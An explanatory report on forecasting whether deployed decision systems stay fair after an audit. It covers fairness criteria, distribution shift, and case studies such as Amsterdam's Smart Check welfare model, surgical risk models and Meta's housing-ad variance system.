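# Predicting whether a deployed model will stay fair: what an auditor must be able to forecast

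## What a fairness audit measures and what can change afterwards

A fairness audit tests whether an automated decision system treats groups of people differently, and by how much. The auditor takes records of people the system has assessed, sorts them by race, sex or another protected characteristic, computes the same rate for each group and compares the results with a limit chosen in advance. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models that can be tested this way, and some lawmakers have made such audits compulsory. In New York City, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the preceding year, according to the summary in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026).

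An audit uses past records, but most people who rely on the result, whether regulators, bank directors or applicants, care about future decisions.

### The rates and the criteria

When a model approves or rejects loan applicants, the *selection rate* is the share of a group that it approves. The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the outcome the model is meant to predict, here repaying the loan. The *true positive rate* is the share approved among people who would repay, and the *false positive rate* is the share approved among people who would not.

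A *fairness criterion* sets a limit on how far rates like these may differ between groups. The *disparity* is the measured difference between those rates, or their ratio.

*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, regardless of who would repay. Auditors often express it as an *impact ratio*, the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. The usual benchmark of 0.8 comes from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act, and the National Law Review reported a timetable for the EEOC to finalize its rescission of them in November 2026, effective January 2027. Although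 the benchmark's legal standing is now poor, 0.8 is still a convenient rule of thumb, including outside hiring.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by approving well-qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And where base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect model, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. They proposed *equalized odds* instead, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group.

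*Calibration* requires predicted probabilities to match the rates at which outcomes occur within each group. For example, among applicants given a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% in each group should repay. The nearest counterpart for yes-or-no decisions is *predictive parity*, which requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group.

These criteria collide when base rates differ. If fewer people in one group would repay, and the model approves the same share of repayers and the same share of non-repayers in both groups, then non-repayers make up more of that group's approvals, and a yes no longer means the same thing. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict into one identity. Write p for a group's base rate and PPV for the share of its selected people who have the outcome. Then

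false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

If two groups have equal PPV but different base rates p, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Scores that are calibrated within each group can have equal averages across groups, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

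The conflict between fairness criteria became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk as white defendants who did not. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of the same Florida data supports both claims. Black defendants reoffended at a rate of 51% and white defendants at 39%, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. An auditor therefore has to name the criterion before anyone can ask whether a system will keep meeting it.

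### A lender that passes

An invented lender makes the arithmetic concrete. It receives applications from two groups. Half of group A would repay and 40% of group B would. In both groups the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. (A real auditor would struggle to know all this, since an applicant who is turned down never gets the chance to repay. The example grants the knowledge for free.)

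A group's selection rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share of the group times its false positive rate (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026, *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*). This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 for group A and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 for group B.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 400 |
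| Would repay, and approved | 400 | 320 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 600 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 100 | 120 |
| Approved in all | 500 | 440 |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 73% |

The impact ratio is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Equalized odds holds exactly. Strict demographic parity fails by six percentage points, and predictive parity fails because a loan to someone in group B is more likely to go bad. To restore predictive parity while still approving 80% of group B's repayers, the lender would have to cut its approval rate for group B's non-repayers from 20% to about 13%, which would violate equalized odds.

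Suppose the lender has chosen equalized odds and an impact ratio of at least 0.8 as its two criteria. It passes both.

### Why a pass does not entail future fairness

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious", meaning that an auditor can compute them using only the joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes, so no one has to inspect the model. The audit result therefore always depends on the applicants as well as the model. The model determines the decision for a given set of features, but how many people in each group have those features, and how many of them repay, depends on who the applicants are at a particular date.

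Even the 80% is an average over whoever applied. Suppose half of group B's repayers had long credit histories and half had short ones, and the model approved 90% of those with long histories and 70% of those with short ones. The lender then advertises to younger people, and four-fifths of group B's repayers now have short histories. The group's true positive rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7, which is 74%. If group A stays at 80%, equalized odds no longer holds, even though the model is the same and no individual applicant became a better or worse risk.

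One such case is enough to show that an unchanged model can meet the criterion in March and fail it in November. A recession that reduced repayment more in one group than in the other could similarly worsen the impact ratio.

The lender's dashboard might not show the problem. If group B makes up a fifth of applicants and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.5% while a six-point gap opens between the groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, criticizes most of the audit literature for evaluating a model at a single point in time, although fairness can degrade after deployment while aggregate performance looks stable.

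*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports a measured example of the same dependence, in a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In the first year, the monthly median number of flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case was 19. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader range of patients, and the figure jumped to 136, though it was still 22 among the original kind of patient. This number measures usefulness rather than fairness, but it is the inverse of PPV, which predictive parity compares across groups.

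Jafta and colleagues found that a fairness threshold may not be valid for a population other than the one it was calibrated on. Their measure counts cases in which, of two comparable people, the one in the neighbourhood with more members of the protected group gets the worse outcome. Chance alone pushes a fair system's score above zero, by an amount that depends on the city's geography. In one pair of simulated cities, the fair system scored 0.0468 and the unfair one 0.0405, so both were misclassified under a single threshold of 0.0441 taken from elsewhere. Thresholds calibrated on each city's own population classified both correctly. Across the simulations, a borrowed threshold flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems as unfair, against an intended 5%. The simulations compare places rather than dates, but an auditor who applies last year's threshold to this year's applicants is also applying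 it to a new population, and would need some reason to think the difference harmless.

Sampling error is a separate problem that makes these worse. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, warn that group-fairness metrics can vary sharply from one resample to the next. A model that passes an audit on a few hundred records may not pass on the whole audited population, let alone a later one.

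To make a prediction from the audit, the auditor must assume, roughly, that next year's system will decide as the audited one did, and that next year's applicants will either resemble the audited ones in every respect that affects the criterion or differ so little that the criterion is still met. Bridge inspections also rely on assumptions about the future, but a bridge inspector can draw on known rates of corrosion and a posted weight limit. For a lending model, the equivalent assumptions usually go unstated, and the lender already expects some of them to be false, such as the assumption that nobody will update the software. Similarly, under New York's twelve-month rule, an employer on the last day before a new audit falls due is relying on a measurement nearly a year old, and the age of the audit is no evidence about what has changed since.

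### Five things to forecast

To supply the premises, an auditor must forecast who will apply, how their features will relate to outcomes, which version of the model will run and with what settings, how staff will use the output, and how people will respond to the decisions.

Under the EEOC guidelines, a large gap in selection rates may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. Likewise, a good result from an audit carried out during an unusual recruiting drive or advertising campaign is a weak guide to an ordinary year.

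The relation between features and outcomes can change for broad reasons, such as the economy, or for clerical ones. For hospital models, Davis and colleagues list changes in clinical practice, patients and information systems, and some of the failures they consider are caused by a revised data standard alone.

A lender may be unable to keep its model unchanged, because vendors issue updates. The owners of one widely used family of surgical risk models revise them twice a year, and Davis and colleagues note that licences for proprietary models may forbid hospitals to recalibrate them locally. Settings matter as much as versions. The most obvious setting is the threshold, the score above which an applicant is approved. A computed example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Their false positive rates differ at any common threshold,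 but moving group B's threshold to 0.30 makes both rates 26.9%. Someone who later restored a single threshold to simplify the configuration would undo this equality without retraining the model.

Staff can also change the outcome because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, an algorithm's estimate is often only an input to a decision that somebody else makes. Suppose the lender's loan officers begin to reject one in ten of the group B applicants the model approved, but none of the group A applicants it approved. Group B's selection rate drops from 44% to 39.6%, and the impact ratio drops from 0.88 to 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold. An audit of the model's output would still show 0.88. For this kind of reason, the EEOC guidelines start with the whole selection process and turn to its components when the total shows adverse impact.

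People's responses are probably the hardest item on the list to foresee. Applicants learn what improves their scores and adjust, some more easily than others. Those who expect a refusal may stop applying, which changes the pool again. A decision can also change the predicted outcome, as when a lender offers budgeting help to borrowers with low scores and more of them repay. Such effects can be hard to distinguish from model drift, as Davis and colleagues found with a second Vanderbilt model, which predicts hospital readmission. Late in the study period, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions seemed to be falling. Either care was improving or the model was drifting out of calibration, and they could not tell which from the ratio alone.

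### Kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the population a model was tested on and the one it is later used on. Three kinds are common.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of people's features changes while the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. After the advertising campaign described above, for example, more applicants had short credit histories, but a person with a given history was just as likely to repay as before.

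In *label shift*, the base rate changes while the features of people with a given outcome stay the same. Asiaee and Aryan imagine a hospital whose model dates from 2019. By 2023, environmental causes have made a disease much more common in one group and no more common in the other, but patients with the disease show the same symptoms as before. They study the version that matters for fairness, in which each group's base rate can change by a different amount.

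In *concept shift*, the link between features and outcome changes. If a credit bureau stops recording medical debts, people whose only negative entries were medical debts will have clean files, and the chance that someone with a clean file repays will change.

These types of shift can overlap. When a disease becomes more common, a patient with a given cough is more likely to have it, so label shift also changes what the features imply about the outcome. An auditor can calculate this change from the base rate alone if the people with each outcome still have the same mix of features as before. Otherwise, the auditor needs fresh outcomes to learn what the features now imply.

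A new model version, or a change in how loan officers treat the score, belongs to none of these kinds. Either can change the decisions while the population stays the same, so an auditor who watched only the applicants' data would miss it.

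## What happened to fairness in systems followed over time

A forecaster usually starts from a track record, which here would show how many systems that passed a fairness audit had failed a year later, and by how much. Nobody can say that well yet, because few researchers have measured the same system's disparity more than once, and those few used different fairness criteria and different periods. In most of their cases the disparity changed, sometimes within months, and it did not always get worse.

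### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers already did this by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit them at home. By the city's figures, more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

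The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The newsroom obtained the code through a public records request and designed tests for it. The city ran the tests on records that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

Smart Check computed a risk score for each application from 15 features. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), these included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

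The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate because the denominator is the whole group. City officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that every group should bear equally.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. In the counts Lighthouse Reports published for this first model, the wrongly flagged share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. Dutch applicants fared worse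 on another criterion, the share of flags that were mistaken, which was 39.6% for them and 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants.

To correct the nationality gap, the city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model than others. Among cases that had merited investigation, it increased the weight of Western nationals and reduced that of non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, and the nationality gap almost vanished in tests. The city did not try to correct other gaps. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap grew after the reweighting.

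The city then, in effect, made a public forecast. It wrote in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a government list of algorithms in public use, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a live pilot that ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse (the register lists April to July). It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

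| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also performed poorly at its main task. In internal tests it had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more applications than they did and was no better at finding the faulty ones. Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project in November 2023.

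### Why the disparity reversed

Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on those labels will tend to overestimate how many cases merit investigation. The pilot produced more false positives than false negatives, so Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and pointed out that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold explains the excess investigations, but it is much less clear that it explains the reversal.

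A simple calculation suggests that the change in base rates does not explain the reversal by itself either. The city's criterion depends on base rates, as demographic parity does in Asiaee and Aryan's analysis, because a group's wrongly flagged share is its false positive rate times the share of the group with sound applications. The first model's figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in that test had sound applications. If the reweighted model equalized the wrongly flagged share on a similar mix of people, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. If 93% of both groups in the pilot had sound applications and the error rates stayed the same, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants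 more often.

The reweighting that balanced the old applications may have been too strong for the new ones. This could explain the nationality result. It fits the gender result poorly, because nobody reweighted by gender, and in tests men were still wrongly flagged more often than women after the reweighting.

The labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that deciding whether a case was "investigation worthy" involved subjective interpretation, and whoever makes that decision also determines which flags count as wrong. If the pilot's reviewers were more lenient towards some groups than earlier reviewers were, the measured disparity would change even if the flags were identical. The pilot's pattern, with women and Dutch applicants worse off, is the same one the city had found among its caseworkers, which may be relevant or a coincidence.

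Chance could explain part of the 22% excess in wrong flags for women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the excess would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.9 to 1.6, which includes equality. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would only just exclude equality.

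The evidence is not enough to separate these explanations. Having one team of reviewers judge a mixed sample of old and new applications, without knowing which was which, would have tested whether the labels were consistent. A longer pilot would have tested whether the result was due to chance. A simultaneous human benchmark would have helped to show whether the applicants themselves had changed, but accounts conflict on whether there was one. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while according to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data when it reran the analysis, so the "before" figures are slightly uncertain too.

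### Surgical risk models over ten years

Smart Check gives two readings from modest numbers of people. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, had 1,739,666 surgical cases and took a reading every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They trained three models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals, one each to predict death, an unplanned return to hospital, and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They copied the structure of a risk calculator that surgeons use but ran the models only on past records, so the predictions could not complicate the readings by affecting anyone's treatment.

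The team compared women with men and Black patients with White patients. Other racial groups were too small to follow by quarter. Their two most relevant measures here are *accuracy*, the share of patients the model puts on the correct side of a risk threshold, and *calibration error*, the average distance between predicted and observed risk.

They froze one copy of each model and recalibrated the other, adjusting its predicted probabilities without retraining it, whenever an automatic detector found that calibration was getting worse among patients as a whole. Over the ten years, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

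| Gap | Frozen model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission accuracy and calibration, Black and White patients | Broadly stable | Little change |
| Readmission accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned nearly to its starting size |
| Mortality accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
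| Pneumonia accuracy, women and men | Widened | No measurable difference |
| Pneumonia calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the frozen model in later years |

The readmission model's overall performance fell more than the other two models' did, but it fell similarly for Black and White patients, so the gap between the two groups barely changed. A drop in overall performance is therefore weak evidence that a disparity has grown.

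The pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. It had started about one percentage point higher for them than for White patients, and the gap widened, which implies that it ended up lower. All three models started out 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, and the difference grew. Some of that difference was to be expected, because women had fewer complications and all patients shared one threshold.

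In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened over the same years that the calibration gap narrowed. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration held steady for women and worsened for men. An auditor tracking only that gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness, even though calibration had not improved for either group.

Recalibration helped most with readmission, where it restored overall accuracy and brought the gap between women and men back to about its 2013 size. In the pneumonia model, it improved calibration for men more than for women, which undid the earlier narrowing of the calibration gap. Davis and colleagues think this probably happened because men made up 91% of cases, so a procedure designed to fix the average mostly fixed men's predictions. They also credit recalibration with reducing the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes,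 although their own statistical test found no effect. The updating method can also affect fairness. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Bilionis and colleagues in which retraining on all past data and retraining on only the latest batch produced different fairness patterns.

The individual results warrant caution. The team tested many gaps without formally correcting for this, though they did use a stricter significance level than usual. With this many patients, a trend can be statistically significant but too small to matter. A test for a straight-line trend can also miss a sudden jump, such as one in 2020, when the pandemic disturbed the rates of all three outcomes.

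### Models with a fairness correction

Amsterdam built its model to satisfy a fairness criterion, which Davis and colleagues had not done, and its correction failed in the first live trial. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such corrections generally hold up under covariate shift. They built 22 corrected models using seven methods, some of which alter the training data, as Amsterdam's did, while others build the criterion into the training or adjust the decisions afterwards. Using five sources of data, they trained each model on an initial dataset and tested it on two later or altered ones.

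None of the 22 models consistently kept both fairness and predictive performance across datasets and criteria. One model, tested on student records, had the worst demographic parity in its group of models in the first two periods and the best in the third. An institution that chose a model by comparing initial audit results would have rejected the one that later did best on that measure.

The researchers also measured how much the important features had shifted in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the disparity that followed. In one university course, the difference between the groups' shifts rose from 0.15 to 0.20, while the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.07 to 0.05. The difference in overall error rates changed direction, even though the same group had shifted more both times. They concluded that the size and direction of the shift do not predict the size and direction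 of the unfairness.

Deho and colleagues partly qualify that conclusion. They found that large disparities were more likely when the important features shifted a lot and by different amounts in each group. Their bank-fraud data shifted little, and its disparities stayed small. An auditor who sees a large, uneven shift therefore has reason to worry, but cannot tell from its size how bad the result will be or which group will suffer.

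The evidence is also limited because only one of the five datasets, the student records, contains several years of natural change. It covers 1,427 students in one course and 1,246 in the other. The team added artificial drift to two of the five datasets, and the bank-fraud data are synthetic records covering eight months. For the last period in the student records, 2020, the analysis assumes that the link between students' online activity and their results stayed the same. That seems unlikely in the first year of the pandemic, so some of the change attributed to covariate shift may be concept shift.

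Earlier studies summarized by Deho and colleagues had mixed results. In one, three corrected models trained on banking data no longer satisfied demographic parity a year after deployment. In another, researchers applied models from one university at a different one and found almost no loss of fairness, but those models had not been corrected.

### House values in Cook County and job shortlists in Barcelona

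Two studies from 2026 follow deployed systems for several years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assessor revalues homes every three years, and owners pay tax in proportion to the assessed value. If the assessor values cheap homes at a higher fraction of their market price than expensive ones, the owners of cheap homes pay too much. Liu mainly studied this disparity between cheap and expensive homes, but also looked at the racial composition of neighbourhoods.

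In the 2017 assessments of the southern suburbs, a home that sold for twice the price of another in the same township was assessed about 27% lower relative to its price. Shortly before the 2020 reassessment, with the 2017 values still in force, the difference was about 23%. Liu reports this as a slope that moved from −0.46 to −0.38, though some of that slope comes from random variation in sale prices rather than bias. The difference shrank without any action by the assessor, because prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods and made the old assessments there less excessive.

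The county then introduced a machine-learning system, which reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. In Chicago it removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes, and the gain lasted through the two years Liu tracked. In the suburbs the price disparity did not detectably change. The northern assessments were already fairly accurate. In the south, rising prices had corrected part of the problem before the new system arrived. Growth then stalled in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest, which left the new values there too high. The Chicago estimate is somewhat uncertain because the comparison involves only three regions.

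When a system's outputs stay fixed, as the Cook County valuations did, a forecaster can tell the direction of the drift by watching which prices rise faster, and anyone can do that. Deho and colleagues found no similar indicator in their data. This may be because a valuation can be compared with a visible market price, whereas a prediction about a student or a borrower can't be checked until the outcome is known.

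*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a hiring service run by the city of Barcelona, in which staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3, and the audit found no record of retraining or of any deliberate attempt to close it.

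Shortlisting rates also fell by half over the period, from about 18% to about 9%, which alone would have cut the gap from 6.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The gap fell further than that, so it also narrowed in relative terms. If the two groups were about equal in size, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, passing the four-fifths threshold. The cause is unknown. More people may have applied for each vacancy, staff may have searched differently, or the vendor, which does not disclose how its matching works, may have changed the platform. About a quarter of the records lack the candidate's gender, and a change in who left it blank could also have affected the figures.

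### How common is fairness drift?

Even within a single study, whether fairness worsened over time depends on the measure. Davis and colleagues found that four of the six accuracy gaps in the frozen surgical models (three outcomes, each by race and by sex) widened significantly over ten years. None of the six calibration gaps widened significantly, and two narrowed. These twelve results are not independent, because the same patients and the same changes in the hospitals affected all of them. A gap can also widen without failing an audit. Davis and colleagues set no limit on the gaps, so their results cannot show how often a system that once met its limit would later have exceeded it.

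Selection also distorts the record, because researchers have more reason to write up a system whose disparity changed than one whose disparity stayed the same. This would make drift look more common than it is. But many systems have no initial measurement, so no one could detect drift in them. Amsterdam tested its model for bias and disclosed the results, but Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

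New York's yearly hiring audits could in principle fill the gap, but few employers publish them. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study in which Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse figures may well not post them, so a series built from these reports would probably understate how often systems fail.

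These cases show that a disparity can reverse within months of a successful test, but they do not provide a yearly probability that an auditor could apply to another system. For the lender in the worked example, the closest match is the banking study that Deho and colleagues cite, in which corrected models violated demographic parity within a year. That study tested three methods on one dataset, and its fairness criterion did not exactly match either of the lender's.

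## Stating exactly what is predicted

The pilot seemed to contradict Amsterdam's public forecast about Smart Check. But the city didn't specify what period the forecast covered, so a defender could say that it described only the earlier tests. The city also claimed fairer treatment on "almost all" sensitive characteristics, so a defender could count any group that came out worse as an exception. To make a testable prediction, an auditor has to decide, before the new data arrive, what result would prove it wrong.

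### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose the lender's auditor writes, "The credit model is fair." No record of future lending could contradict that.

The vendor may update the software next spring, so the auditor first names the model: "Version 1 of the credit model, with today's approval threshold, is fair." This prediction no longer applies if the lender installs version 2. An auditor who wants to cover the lender's decisions under any software it runs must also forecast the updates.

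The prediction should also specify the population and the groups. Fairness to groups A and B among all applicants differs from fairness among completed applications. If people in group B more often gave up halfway through a confusing form, only the first definition would include them.

The auditor then replaces "fair" with the lender's two criteria, an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and equalized odds. Real groups almost never have exactly equal rates, so equalized odds needs a *margin*, the smallest disparity that the auditor decides in advance to treat as important. Here the margin is five percentage points. With a disparity of that size, 50 of every 1,000 creditworthy people in group B would be refused loans that they would have received at group A's rate. Statistics cannot determine the margin, because someone has to judge whether that many refusals are tolerable.

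The prediction also needs a *horizon*, the period it covers, and a rule for averaging within it. If the lender handles equal numbers of applications in each half of the year, a gap of ten points through June and none afterwards averages five points over the year. That would meet a five-point limit on the yearly average, but the gap would be double the limit in every month through June if the limit applied monthly.

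Last, the auditor says how likely the prediction is to come true. The full claim now reads:

> For all loan applications that the lender decides in 2027 using version 1 of the model and today's approval threshold, group B's selection rate will be at least 0.8 times group A's. Over the year, the groups' true positive rates will differ by at most five percentage points, and so will their false positive rates. The auditor puts the probability that all three conditions will hold at 90%.

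A single failure would show that the prediction was wrong, but not that the auditor was wrong to give it a 90% probability. Testing that probability would require collecting many of the auditor's 90% predictions and checking whether about one in ten failed. The 90% also differs from the confidence level of an interval around an audit result, which accounts for sampling error in a past measurement but not for anything that happens later.

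The lender can compute the selection rates in this version immediately, but it learns whether approved applicants repay only after months or years, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Later data therefore could not refute the equalized-odds part unless the lender took an extra step, such as approving a small random sample of applicants the model would reject. If the lender refuses, the auditor would do better to predict something observable, such as the share of approved borrowers in each group who make every payment in their first year. That is closer to predictive parity than to equalized odds, and the auditor should disclose the change.

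Auditors may also want to add conditions to a prediction. "Provided that the lender offers the same products" is reasonable, since anyone can check it. But "provided that market conditions remain normal" would excuse almost any failed prediction, because "normal" is so vague.

### The Meta housing-advertisement settlement

A legal settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, contains a real claim of this kind. In June 2022 the US government sued the company over how it delivered housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw these ads relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Meta settled within days, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a corrective system. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced numerical targets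 for that system.

Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, advertisers compete for it in an automatic auction, and Meta usually bids on their behalf. Meta's Variance Reduction System periodically compares the audience a housing ad has reached so far with the audience it could have reached, then raises or lowers the bids to bring the two closer together (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*).

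The gap between these audiences is the ad's *variance*, which has nothing to do with the variance in statistics textbooks. Its unit is the impression, one display of an ad to one person. For each group, Meta takes two figures:

- the *eligible share*, which is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that people matching the ad's targeting received in the previous 30 days
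- the *delivered share*, which is the group's share of this ad's own impressions.

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. This is roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to make the shares match.

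*Coverage* is the percentage of ads whose variance is within a limit. The agreement set separate targets for sex and race, for variance limits of 5% and 10%, and for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000. Meta had to report its results every four months, and an outside consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked them.

| Part of the claim | Lender | Meta, September to December 2023 |
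|---|---|---|
| System | Version 1, today's threshold | Whatever version Meta was running |
| Population | All loan applications | US housing ads with at least 300 impressions |
| Groups | A and B | Women and men; four estimated racial or ethnic groups |
| Criterion | Impact ratio and equalized odds | Variance |
| Margin | Ratio of at least 0.8; gaps of at most five points | Variance of at most 10% for 90.2% of ads (sex) and 80.1% (race) |
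| Horizon | 2027 | Four months |
| Confidence | 90% | None, because this was an obligation and not a forecast |

Meta met both of those targets. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), coverage for the period was 93.8% for sex and 81.3% for race. The targets had risen in stages during 2023, from the level in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reports. These are the results for ads with at least 300 impressions, at the 10% limit:

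| Period | Sex, target | Sex, result | Race, target | Race, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 80.6% | 87.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| May–August 2023 | 84.8% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| September–December 2023 | 90.2% | 93.8% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| January–April 2024 | 90.2% | 94.2% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| May–August 2024 | 90.2% | 93.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |

### What Meta could do and still comply

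When a target is precise, outsiders can see how much it permits. In late 2023, nearly one in five housing ads exceeded the 10% limit for race, and no target restricted how far over the limit those ads could go.

The 10% limit is also loose for small groups. African Americans made up 9.97% of the synthetic population that Guidehouse built to test Meta's calculations. If an ad with that eligible audience went to no African Americans, and every other group's share rose, its variance would be 9.97% and the ad would count as compliant. A limit on the ratio between delivered and eligible shares would catch this.

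Imana and colleagues also object that coverage gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could in principle reach its targets by correcting mostly small advertisers' ads. And because variance counts impressions, showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women can balance the figures without informing any more women about the home. In their paired tests, the system reduced variance, but the ads it adjusted reached fewer individuals and cost more per person reached. A company can meet an exact criterion without giving people the benefit they hoped for, in this case hearing about more housing.

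### How far the Meta figures can be trusted

Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's figures to the decimal point. The match is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weak evidence that the underlying data were accurate. Guidehouse also ran synthetic data through Meta's process. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads of its own.

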